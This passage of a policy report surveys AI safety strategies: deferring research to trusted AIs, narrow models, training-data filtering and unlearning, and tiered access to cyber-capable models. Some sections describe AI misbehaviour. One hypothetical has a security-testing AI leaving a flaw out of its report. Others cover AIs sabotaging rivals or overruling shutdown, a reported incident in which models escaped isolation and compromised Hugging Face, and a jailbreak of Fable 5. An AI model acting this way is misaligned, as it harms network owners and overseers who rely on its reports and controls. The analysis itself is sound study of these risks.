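This addresses the objection that the risk compounds with each step, which assumed a constant risk. Suppose the risk is 2% in the first step and each generation halves it for the next. The risks of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on add up to less than 4%, however many steps there are. If each generation is instead slightly worse at noticing flaws, the risk grows and the chain fails sooner. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works and worries that it may be very hard to get into.

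Carlsmith gives a reason to take this route even if people could align a superintelligence by themselves. Building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher is no harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could build the researcher first and have its help with the rest.

However, the AIs would have limited time, since less careful developers may be close behind. Staying in the basin takes effort on top of the work of making AIs more capable. Greenblatt says this extra effort could be negligible, or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. The AIs could gain time by negotiating with rivals, sabotaging them, or sharing better alignment methods with them.

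Greenblatt puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks at over 90%, with a question mark, given a good start and a small or moderate lead of about a month. That figure leaves out the chance of getting a good start. If that chance were 50%, and a bad start always ended in failure, a 90% chance after a good start would mean a 45% chance overall. Greenblatt says he is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference goes well.

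Some of Greenblatt's doubts are about the companies. An AI with good judgement might tell its developer that the company has been reckless, which gives the company a reason to train that honesty out. It might also advise slowing down, but its good dispositions would be of limited use if the company's leaders ignored the advice. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk.

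### Small flaws in a more capable AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs whose motives are even somewhat wrong will become catastrophic once they are powerful enough. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), replies that this depends on what the AI is trying to do. If it pursues a long-term goal as hard as it can, a small error in the goal may be disastrous. He thinks more error is tolerable in an AI that follows instructions safely. For example, an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of a good report would write slightly bad reports, but it would need a very different motive to seize the world's computers to write more of them.

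This is a good reply to the claim that any flaw is fatal, but some flaws do become more dangerous. In the numerical example above, the AI's motives did no harm until its chance of success passed 90%. A weakness in what an AI refuses to do can likewise stay hidden until the AI has a tempting enough option.

Looking for such weaknesses would also be harder. Carlsmith notes that as capability grows, fewer tests are safe to run. If an AI is superhuman at manipulation, even talking to it at length may be dangerous.

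Carlsmith therefore recommends that developers make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, test it again, and then give it those options. Suppose someone seems extremely nice and isn't deceiving you. Giving them the chance to kill you and take your money is riskier if you first give them a new drug that raises their intelligence. Carlsmith doubts that any amount of testing would completely remove the uncertainty, but he says the same would be true of a human with enhanced intelligence. MIRI's preferred alternative therefore has this difficulty too.

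### Obedience and misuse

So far, this section has discussed the danger of AI takeover. Good dispositions help much less against misuse, and some dispositions that prevent a takeover make misuse easier. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* describes an AI whose only motive is to keep taking and following commands from its *principals*, the people it answers to. Such an AI would not rebel, but it would follow commands just as faithfully from a principal who wanted to overthrow a government.

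This applies to AI research as well as to more obvious weapons. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind describing the risk from automated AI research as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". Anyone who controlled such a model could order it to build a dangerous one, and an obedient model would do the work well.

Greenblatt doesn't claim to solve this. He leaves open which group the AIs should answer to, and he is mainly describing AIs that do safety work in a trusted setting. Using weaker AIs reduces the harm if someone steals one or an insider uses one to seize power. But he thinks that by the time AIs are capable enough for deference, theft or misuse would probably already do very large damage, so developers should have strong defences in place.

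The natural answer is to train the AI to refuse harmful orders, but this requires it to judge its principals' orders, which is in tension with obedience. An AI that may overrule people when it thinks they are wrong might also overrule a decision to shut it down. Developers can reduce the conflict by training the AI to decline tasks but never resist correction, so that a principal whose order it declines can still retrain it or switch it off.

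But a corrupt principal can retrain the model until it stops refusing. So can a thief who has copied the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. Refusals therefore protect people only while someone trustworthy controls the model.

### A request to test a network

Even while the developer keeps control, the AI has to decide which orders are harmful. Suppose someone asks it to look for weaknesses in a company's network, break in wherever it can, and list what it finds. Companies pay security testers to do this, but an intruder would want the same list.

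When a network's owner asks an AI to test it for weaknesses, whether the work is safe depends largely on the AI's disposition. A well-disposed AI stays within the part of the network that the owner has agreed to, stops once it has shown that a weakness is real, and reports everything it finds. An AI with bad aims could do the same work equally well but leave one weakness out of the report to exploit later, and the owner might never find out.

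Disposition also matters when a requester reveals a harmful purpose. A well-disposed AI refuses someone who says they want to steal the customer records. A request to avoid detection by the company's security staff is suspicious but harder to judge, because companies sometimes hire testers to find out whether their staff would notice an attack.

Now suppose that the owner and the intruder send the same message, with the same letter of authorisation, which the intruder has forged. The AI has the same information in both cases, so its disposition gives it no way to treat them differently. It has to choose one policy for everyone who sends such a message. Let *q* be the share of them who are intruders, *b* the benefit of helping an owner, and *h* the harm from helping an intruder. Helping does more good than harm if

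(1 − *q*)*b* > *qh*, or equivalently *q* < *b*/(*b* + *h*).

If helping an intruder does 99 times as much harm as helping an owner does good, the AI should help only when fewer than one requester in a hundred is an intruder. With one intruder among fifty requesters, it should refuse all fifty, which leaves 49 owners without a test. A better disposition can make the AI weigh the possible harm against the loss to owners more sensibly, but it can't remove either.

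The AI can ask for more evidence, though attackers will learn what it asks for. It might ask the requester to prove control of a server by putting a particular file on it, but an intruder who has already broken into the server can do that too. It might instead send its findings only to the security address that the company publishes. This is little trouble for a real owner and keeps the findings from most intruders, though not from any who can read the company's email. A much better safeguard would require someone to check who the requester is before the AI starts work.

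## The view that narrow models can supply the benefit without the danger

People who favour narrow models would rather rely on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities than on its judgement about who is asking. An intruder with a forged letter of authorisation can't use a model to break into a network if the model doesn't have that ability. They reject the central argument's claim that the capability a job needs must also be the capability a catastrophe needs. They think the two look inseparable mainly because people picture one general agent doing every job.

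The best example for this view is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use its predictions to study diseases and design drugs, and no person could make them unaided. Yet AlphaFold can't plan, write programs or persuade anyone. A more accurate version would be no closer to seizing power, so AlphaFold doesn't fit the idea that all AI systems lie on a single scale of capability and become dangerous past some point.

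### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a general proposal on this idea. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that most studies of superintelligence pictured a mind inside a single agent pursuing its goals. He started instead from what AI developers do, which is to build systems that perform tasks, and he called these systems *services*. An entry on the Alignment Forum (2020) defines a service as a system that produces a limited result for some task, using limited resources and time. These limits don't restrict the intelligence applied to the task, so superhuman translation would count as a service even though it takes detailed knowledge of history, science and engineering.

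Drexler argues that a collection of services could take on new kinds of jobs, because building a new service is research and development, which is itself a set of tasks that services can perform. "Automated service development is general intelligence," he wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the slides for a workshop talk. On this view, the services could build an agent if somebody wanted one, but progress doesn't depend on it.

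Cyber defence might use separate services to find flaws in code, draft patches, and check whether the patched program still works. None of them would need a goal that lasts beyond its work on the current file, so none would have the longer-term goals that Carlsmith considers necessary for seeking power.

Drexler described his framework as partly a description of AI development and partly a recommendation. Developers have mostly not followed the recommendation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes training a single model on hundreds of kinds of tasks together, because the company found that training on them together improved the model's performance on all of them.

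### A predictor that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without taking actions to change it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other answers questions by working out how probable an answer is, given those theories and their uncertainty. Such a system could contain extensive knowledge of every subject, so it is narrow only in how it uses that knowledge.

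Bengio and colleagues want it to help human scientists, to help build safer and smarter AI, and to act as a guardrail on other companies' agents. In its role as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action *a* leads to harm, and block the action unless

*P*(harm | *a*) < *ε*,

where *ε* is the risk that people are willing to accept. The choice of *ε* is harder than it looks. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. The limit therefore has to be much stricter for an agent that works for months than for one that answers a single request.

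A predictor can still influence events. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election may change how people vote. A system rewarded for real-world accuracy might therefore learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would remove this incentive by fixing the training objective independently of what happens in the world, and by asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the predictor doesn't exist or has no effect. They also claim that the objective has a single best solution, which training approaches more closely as developers add computing power. If so, a larger Scientist AI would be safer. They cite evidence that today's systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as they grow.

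In July 2026 LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, published a mathematical framework for this argument. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) presents the framework as a formal safety case. LawZero's design principle is that a system can have any depth of understanding without having preferences about how the world turns out. Much of the case is still theoretical, and it addresses takeover far better than misuse. An honest predictor would tell a poisoner which poison works unless another safeguard withheld the answer. As such a safeguard, Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to screen the outputs of the first.

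Specialised predictors could also be less prone to safety refusals. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests whether AI systems can predict the results of laboratory experiments. Two leading general models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. As a result, only 28 of the 116 tasks had scores for all thirteen systems, while 94 had scores for the other eleven. Developers make general models cautious about biology because those models can help with so many biological tasks. A model that could only predict the outcome of one kind of experiment would need less of this caution, though developers could also relax the refusals of general models for scientists they have vetted.

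### Leaving knowledge out

Developers who want a broadly useful model can try to remove its dangerous capabilities, most directly by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of this method, using biology.

The filter had two stages. The first passed any document containing fewer than two keywords from a list that another AI model had drawn from papers on sensitive biology. Over 90% of documents passed. In the second stage, a small language model classified each remaining document by whether it was really about the unwanted topics. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

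The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained a baseline model on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document that the keywords had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

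O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while guessing would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

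The filtered models also resisted further training on the missing material for longer than models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. They withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not a lot in absolute terms, because someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

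The result has limits that matter for advanced AI. The models were small, and the team didn't train them to follow instructions or act as agents. When a question came with a passage containing the dangerous information needed to answer it, the filtered models did about as well as the baseline. An agent that can search the internet can usually find such a passage, although a person with the same search tool could find it too. Combining filtering with other safeguards helped, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

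O'Brien and colleagues also asked why filtering worked here when other researchers had found that it did little to prevent toxic language. They suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on any particular fact. In this report's terms, filtering can remove some capabilities but is a poor way to improve dispositions.

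### Suppressing it or confining it

*Unlearning* means removing knowledge after a model has acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading unlearning method called circuit breaking, in which a developer trains small additions to the network on two sets of text. The additions must leave the network's internal activity unchanged on harmless text, but push it in an unrelated direction on text about the unwanted topic, so that the network can't use it. If *h* is the original activity and *h*′ the new activity, the aim is *h*′ ≈ *h* for harmless text and *h*′ · *h* ≈ 0 for text about the unwanted topic.

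Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when nobody tampered with the model. It also made the model bad at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do. But further training on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models stayed as they were. This is probably because unlearning methods such as circuit breaking mostly hide knowledge that the network still contains. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

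A newer idea is to decide in advance where in the network the knowledge will go. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They reserved some of a small model's parameters for biology. When the model trained on a document labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed. After training, the researchers set those parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of biology and left its other knowledge largely intact.

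This method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does. If a filter misses a document, its contents spread through the whole network, whereas a network with a region reserved for biology tends to store even unlabelled biology there. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge that a standard unlearning method had suppressed. Confinement would also suit dual-use work particularly well, because a developer could give vetted scientists the complete model and everyone else a version without the reserved region. It would need to work in far larger models before anyone could rely on it for that.

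### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is a specialised scientific model that learned from DNA instead of text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from across the tree of life. Because they planned to let anyone download the model, they left out the viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. When they tested the model, it predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly and was close to useless at predicting how mutations would affect the proteins of human viruses.

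Later tests were less reassuring. Black, Hanke and colleagues reported in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that they had restored part of the missing ability. Wei, Che and colleagues found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) that others could quickly recover some of it, and that the published model already contained some relevant information despite the exclusion. This is not very surprising. Viruses use the same genetic code as the cells they reproduce in, so a model that has learned how DNA works in general has also learned something about viruses.

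Filtering makes a general model safer for the public, but it also hinders biodefence researchers, because a model that knows little about human viruses can't do much to help design a vaccine against one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a solution for models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer could train a model without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only when a trusted user is asking. The weakness they found, that a filtered model can still use what it reads, would then be an advantage.

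### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove the ability to find and exploit software flaws from a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters and whose weights Moonshot planned to publish. This ability had risen steadily during development. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training text and to security tasks in the *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The company removed the security material and tasks from the version it released and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid publishing a model that would push the limit of what any AI can do in cyberattacks.

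Moonshot also tested a version without the cuts to its hacking skills, which was unusually informative. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, along with those of the previous model and a Chinese rival.

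| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the security material lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. That fraction slightly understates the effect, because scores have less room to move near 100%. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Comparing the odds of success, which allows for the ceiling, puts the loss at a little over a quarter of the gain, so most of the improvement remained by either measure.

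The natural explanation is that writing an exploit is mostly programming. It requires reading unfamiliar code closely, guessing how it behaves in odd circumstances, and patiently testing the guess. Training on ordinary software work improves all of these skills. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports outside tests that fit this explanation. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on a test of general command-line work rose from 13% to 67%, and on one cybersecurity test from 58% to 95%. A physics score rose only from 23% to 25%. A general model's abilities can therefore improve at different rates, but coding and hacking improved together even though Moonshot was trying to hold back the hacking ability.

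Moonshot's experiment doesn't prove this explanation. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security, and the filter may have missed some material. A model trained on no security writing might have scored much lower. But the test would still have given it the source code. Filtering helps least when a model can work out what it needs from the material it is given, as in this test and the questions that came with a passage containing the answer.

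The 81% figure also doesn't measure the share of real systems that the model could break into. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint evaluation by American and British government institutes in which the older K3 never ran code of its choosing on any of 41 tasks in another test, ExploitBench. K3 had solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, where success meant running such code. CAISI, the American institute, scored K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, so it must have earned those points at earlier stages of the attack. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative than either score alone.

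In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave a clearer picture of what the released model can do. It reports results from three *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the British institute uses to test how far a model can get in a multi-step attack. On these, K3.1 Pro was the first downloadable model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot arguably kept to its stated aim, since closed models had reached that level months earlier. But anyone can now download a model with that level of skill, despite a serious attempt to reduce it.

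### Narrow tools in the wrong hands

A narrow model can still be dangerous. A model that only turned software flaws into working exploits would be as narrow as AlphaFold, and criminals would pay well for it. It might pose little danger of takeover, because it would have no plans of its own, but it would be more dangerous when misused than a general model that often refuses. Biology has a milder form of the same problem, since a model that predicts which compounds are poisonous can help people avoid them or find them.

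Developers can't always choose which side of a skill to specialise in, either. The Chinese company Z.ai set out to make its model GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws, and rewarded it in training for finding them. The model became the best on one benchmark of that skill, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it also got better at building exploits, and that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. The versions of its models that OpenAI makes for security work are also specialised for a purpose that attackers share. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that gap closed with the next model.

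### Competition from general agents

A narrow system also has to be good enough that people will use it instead of a general agent. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make an agent safer: limit its knowledge to one field, the actions it can take, or how far ahead it can plan. Each limit makes the agent less useful for some jobs, and a company that accepts such limits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

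AlphaFold shows that a narrow model can outperform general ones when the task is well defined and plenty of the right data exists. Security and AI research are less well defined, because researchers have to read code, run experiments, notice when a result makes no sense and decide what to try next. K3.1 Pro improved most on tasks like these, which involve many steps and tool use, and Mythos Preview's security skills likewise came from general improvements.

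Limited systems also need more of people's time. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the alignment wiki Arbital, considers an AI that carries out limited orders and checks with its users as it goes. The article reports some hope that this would make alignment easier, if only by reducing the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A commenter replies that people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. They might have to consult other AIs to make those decisions, and those AIs would also need human decisions, so the human effort could grow exponentially. Letting another AI make the decisions would reduce that effort, but would put something very like a general agent in charge of the group of tools.

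### Joining the parts

Even if each narrow model is safe on its own, somebody can connect several into a dangerous system. Suppose a serious cyberattack takes four abilities: choosing a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and moving through the network. Four separate services might each have one. A short program that passes each service's output to the next would have all four, without any retraining.

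Separation still has some value. An attacker who connects the services needs access to all of them, and the owner of each could notice the attack in progress. Separation is also a real obstacle to AI takeover, because an AI that can only find flaws has no way to arrange the other steps. But this protection depends on people keeping the services apart, and defenders also benefit from connecting them. A company that wants its software patched overnight would like one system that finds the flaw, writes the patch, tests it and installs it.

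Drexler's own proposal raises the problem on a larger scale. He proposed reaching comprehensive services by automating AI research and development, which he expected to lead to "recursive technology improvement". That process could move too fast for people to oversee, even if no single agent in it sought power. Even if each service stopped when it finished its task, together they could quickly build a much more capable AI.

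### Which jobs can be split

Biodefence is the most promising of the four. Much of the work consists of well-defined predictions, such as the shape of a protein or the spread of an outbreak, and a model that makes them needs no ability to plan or persuade, so it would present almost no danger of takeover. The knowledge that would help build a weapon is also fairly concentrated in the training data, which is why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance*, though the tests of Evo 2 suggest that it is less concentrated in DNA than in text. The exception is work on dangerous pathogens, where defenders need the knowledge that a filter removes.

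In cyber defence, the useful skill seems unlikely to stay separate from the harmful one for long. Both follow from being good at programming, and Moonshot's attempt to remove the harmful skill left most of it in place. Some parts of the work may still be separable, such as checking whether a patch works. A tool that does only this gives an attacker little help, and defenders need many such checks.

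Alignment research is harder to divide this way. A narrow monitor that reads another model's output and flags deception would be useful without being able to do research. A Scientist AI could suggest which experiment to run next, and people could run it. This would remove much of the risk that the AI sabotages the research, which is MIRI's biggest worry. The results could still help capabilities research, because anyone who reads a useful result can apply it. It is harder to say whether such a system could do enough of the research to matter, since the plan calls for AI that carries out whole projects.

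Strategic advice requires a model of other people. The Arbital article describes an AI with great knowledge of the physical world that would model human minds only in very limited ways. Such a system could safely design a better battery, but it would be a poor adviser in a negotiation. Forecasting is easier to separate from persuasion than negotiating is. A predictor could give a minister the probability that a treaty will hold without being trained to change the other side's mind, while people did the negotiating.

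## The view that defenders should get the capability first

Moonshot tried to remove the hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of it remained. A developer in that position can still decide who gets the model first, and supporters of differential access want software maintainers to get it before others do.

### From safe technologies to trusted users

The idea comes from *differential technological development*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He thought a ban on a commercially valuable technology would probably fail, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted them to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines and diagnostics and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

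Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more optimistic version of the idea in 2023, called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He mainly argued for speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as those for cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He also wanted defences that don't depend on a powerful central authority.

Both proposals assume that people can tell which technologies are defensive. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that they often can. A missile shield protects a country but also makes it safer for that country to strike first. Some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, while Bostrom warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gave it only to his own side, though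 Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly defensive on balance. Bostrom's original paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help with other dangers, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now call that defensive.

Nielsen grants that the sorting is often easy for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. But people want to use the idea for long-run decisions about new technologies, where he finds the question very complicated. He recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with different views.

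An AI that finds software flaws is a harder case than any of these because it plainly helps both attackers and defenders, and more information would not change that. Bostrom briefly considered such cases, and called developments neutral for security if they help offence and defence equally, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them. Differential access starts roughly from that exception. Even if nobody can favour the defensive half of a capability, people can still influence who gets access to it, when they get it, and whether they receive the model itself or only its results. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI says access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This fits Buterin's version rather badly, since somebody has to decide whom to trust.

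### Grading models and defenders

Differential access comes in three strengths, and the choice depends mainly on how dangerous the model is. A developer can *promote access* to a fairly harmless model by releasing it openly and helping important defenders use it. With a more dangerous model, the developer can *manage access* by giving different users different amounts of the capability. If a model would give an ordinary criminal the abilities of a state, the developer can *deny by default* and admit only a few closely watched defenders.

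The developer has to grade both the model and the people who want it. One scale for models runs from 0, no skill in security, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state's hackers. A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another should count as a 5, because an attacker will use whatever it does best. Defenders rank higher if they can use the model competently and keep it secure, and if many other people depend on them. An operating system maker does well on both counts, since one fix protects everyone who runs the system. That reach also makes the company an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, which might gain access to the model if they broke in.

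Under managed access, a large software maker might get the model with almost no safeguards. A smaller security firm might be able to have it write proof-of-concept exploits, but not plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version. Drawing these lines is difficult because most offensive skills have a defensive counterpart:

| What an attacker does | What a defender does |
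|---|---|
| Researches a target | Monitors threats and the organisation's own systems |
| Writes malware and other attack tools | Writes and automates security tools |
| Uses hacking tools for the routine steps of an operation | Runs and adjusts security tools and controls |
| Stays hidden during and after an attack | Detects intruders and responds to them |
| Gets in by exploiting flaws or deceiving people | Writes safer software, fixes flaws and closes off ways in |

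Offensive and defensive skills overlap more in some rows of the table than in others. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder plans to fix it or exploit it. Hiding from a security team and catching an intruder are opposite tasks, although each takes knowledge of the other. A developer could therefore help nearly everyone with detection but limit help with evasion to professional testers.

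Restricting access to a model is also risky, because attackers may steal the model or build their own and use it against defenders who have never used anything comparable. This situation is known as an *offensive overhang*. It is why even policies that deny access by default normally make exceptions for some defenders.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access fairly tightly at first. In spring 2026 it accidentally published a draft blog post warning of coming models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond (Fortune, 2026). In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, who used it to scan their own code and found thousands of serious flaws.

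In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose partners whose code, if successfully attacked, could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and companies and nonprofits that maintain widely used code. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

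Two hundred organisations is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools. The company said it could not yet release the model generally because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

One way to reach more people is to give them a model's results without access to the model. In August, Anthropic let enterprise customers run scans with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. A customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't instruct the model to write an exploit. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That seems right,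 but a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, and anyone can get the source code of an open-source program.

### Three tiers of verification

Since October, Anthropic has also offered Mythos models through a wider scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides them into three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
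|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

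Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence that they do this work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and must attest to background checks and tighter security. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. All tiers forbid extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Anthropic generally keeps users' data to watch for misuse. Approved users may still have some requests refused.

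Identity checks verify the requester, which a model can't do by itself. In the example of the forged letter, one of every fifty requesters was an intruder, and the model should have refused them all. Suppose identity checks stop nineteen of every twenty intruders and no owners. The share of intruders then falls to about one in a thousand, and the model should help. Real checks will also turn away some honest applicants, and they don't stop an intruder who takes over an approved account.

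### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI has given more people access from the start. It first described tiered access in December 2025, after its models' scores on a common type of hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in three months. It launched the scheme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). TechInformed reports that by mid-April the company was extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the higher tiers. In its action plan that month, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and access for only a few organisations. It argued that the best way to reduce the national risk was to equip trusted defenders faster than their adversaries could adapt.

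*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber that OpenAI added in May. In June OpenAI introduced a more capable cyber model and announced a partner programme with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Participating security companies can build GPT-5.5, with trusted access, into the products and services they sell, so a customer with no security staff could benefit without applying to OpenAI.

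OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published in October, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. It says governments should require AI developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and their users to secure the systems they control. It also recommends investment in fixing old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. A better model won't fix these problems unless someone has the time and authority to act on its findings.

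The same blueprint discusses the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking skills fully. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Vetted defenders also receive models with reduced safeguards, and checking who they are doesn't stop a model from going beyond what they asked for.

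### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block potentially dangerous requests). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard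 to the whole industry.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the company, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws, an ordinary defensive job.

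Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the finding as minor. But if its comparison with the other models is accurate, the suspension took very little from attackers and more from defenders. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 because of a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, although their access had never depended on those safeguards.

Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thought the government really wanted to block everyone and had used export law to do it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Swire compared the situation to the early 1990s, when US rules treated encryption products as munitions. Those rules created an awkward split between what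 Americans could use at home and what they could share abroad, and the Clinton administration later loosened many of them.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on June 26. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the remaining controls ended on June 30, 18 days after they began, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and computing power for testing.

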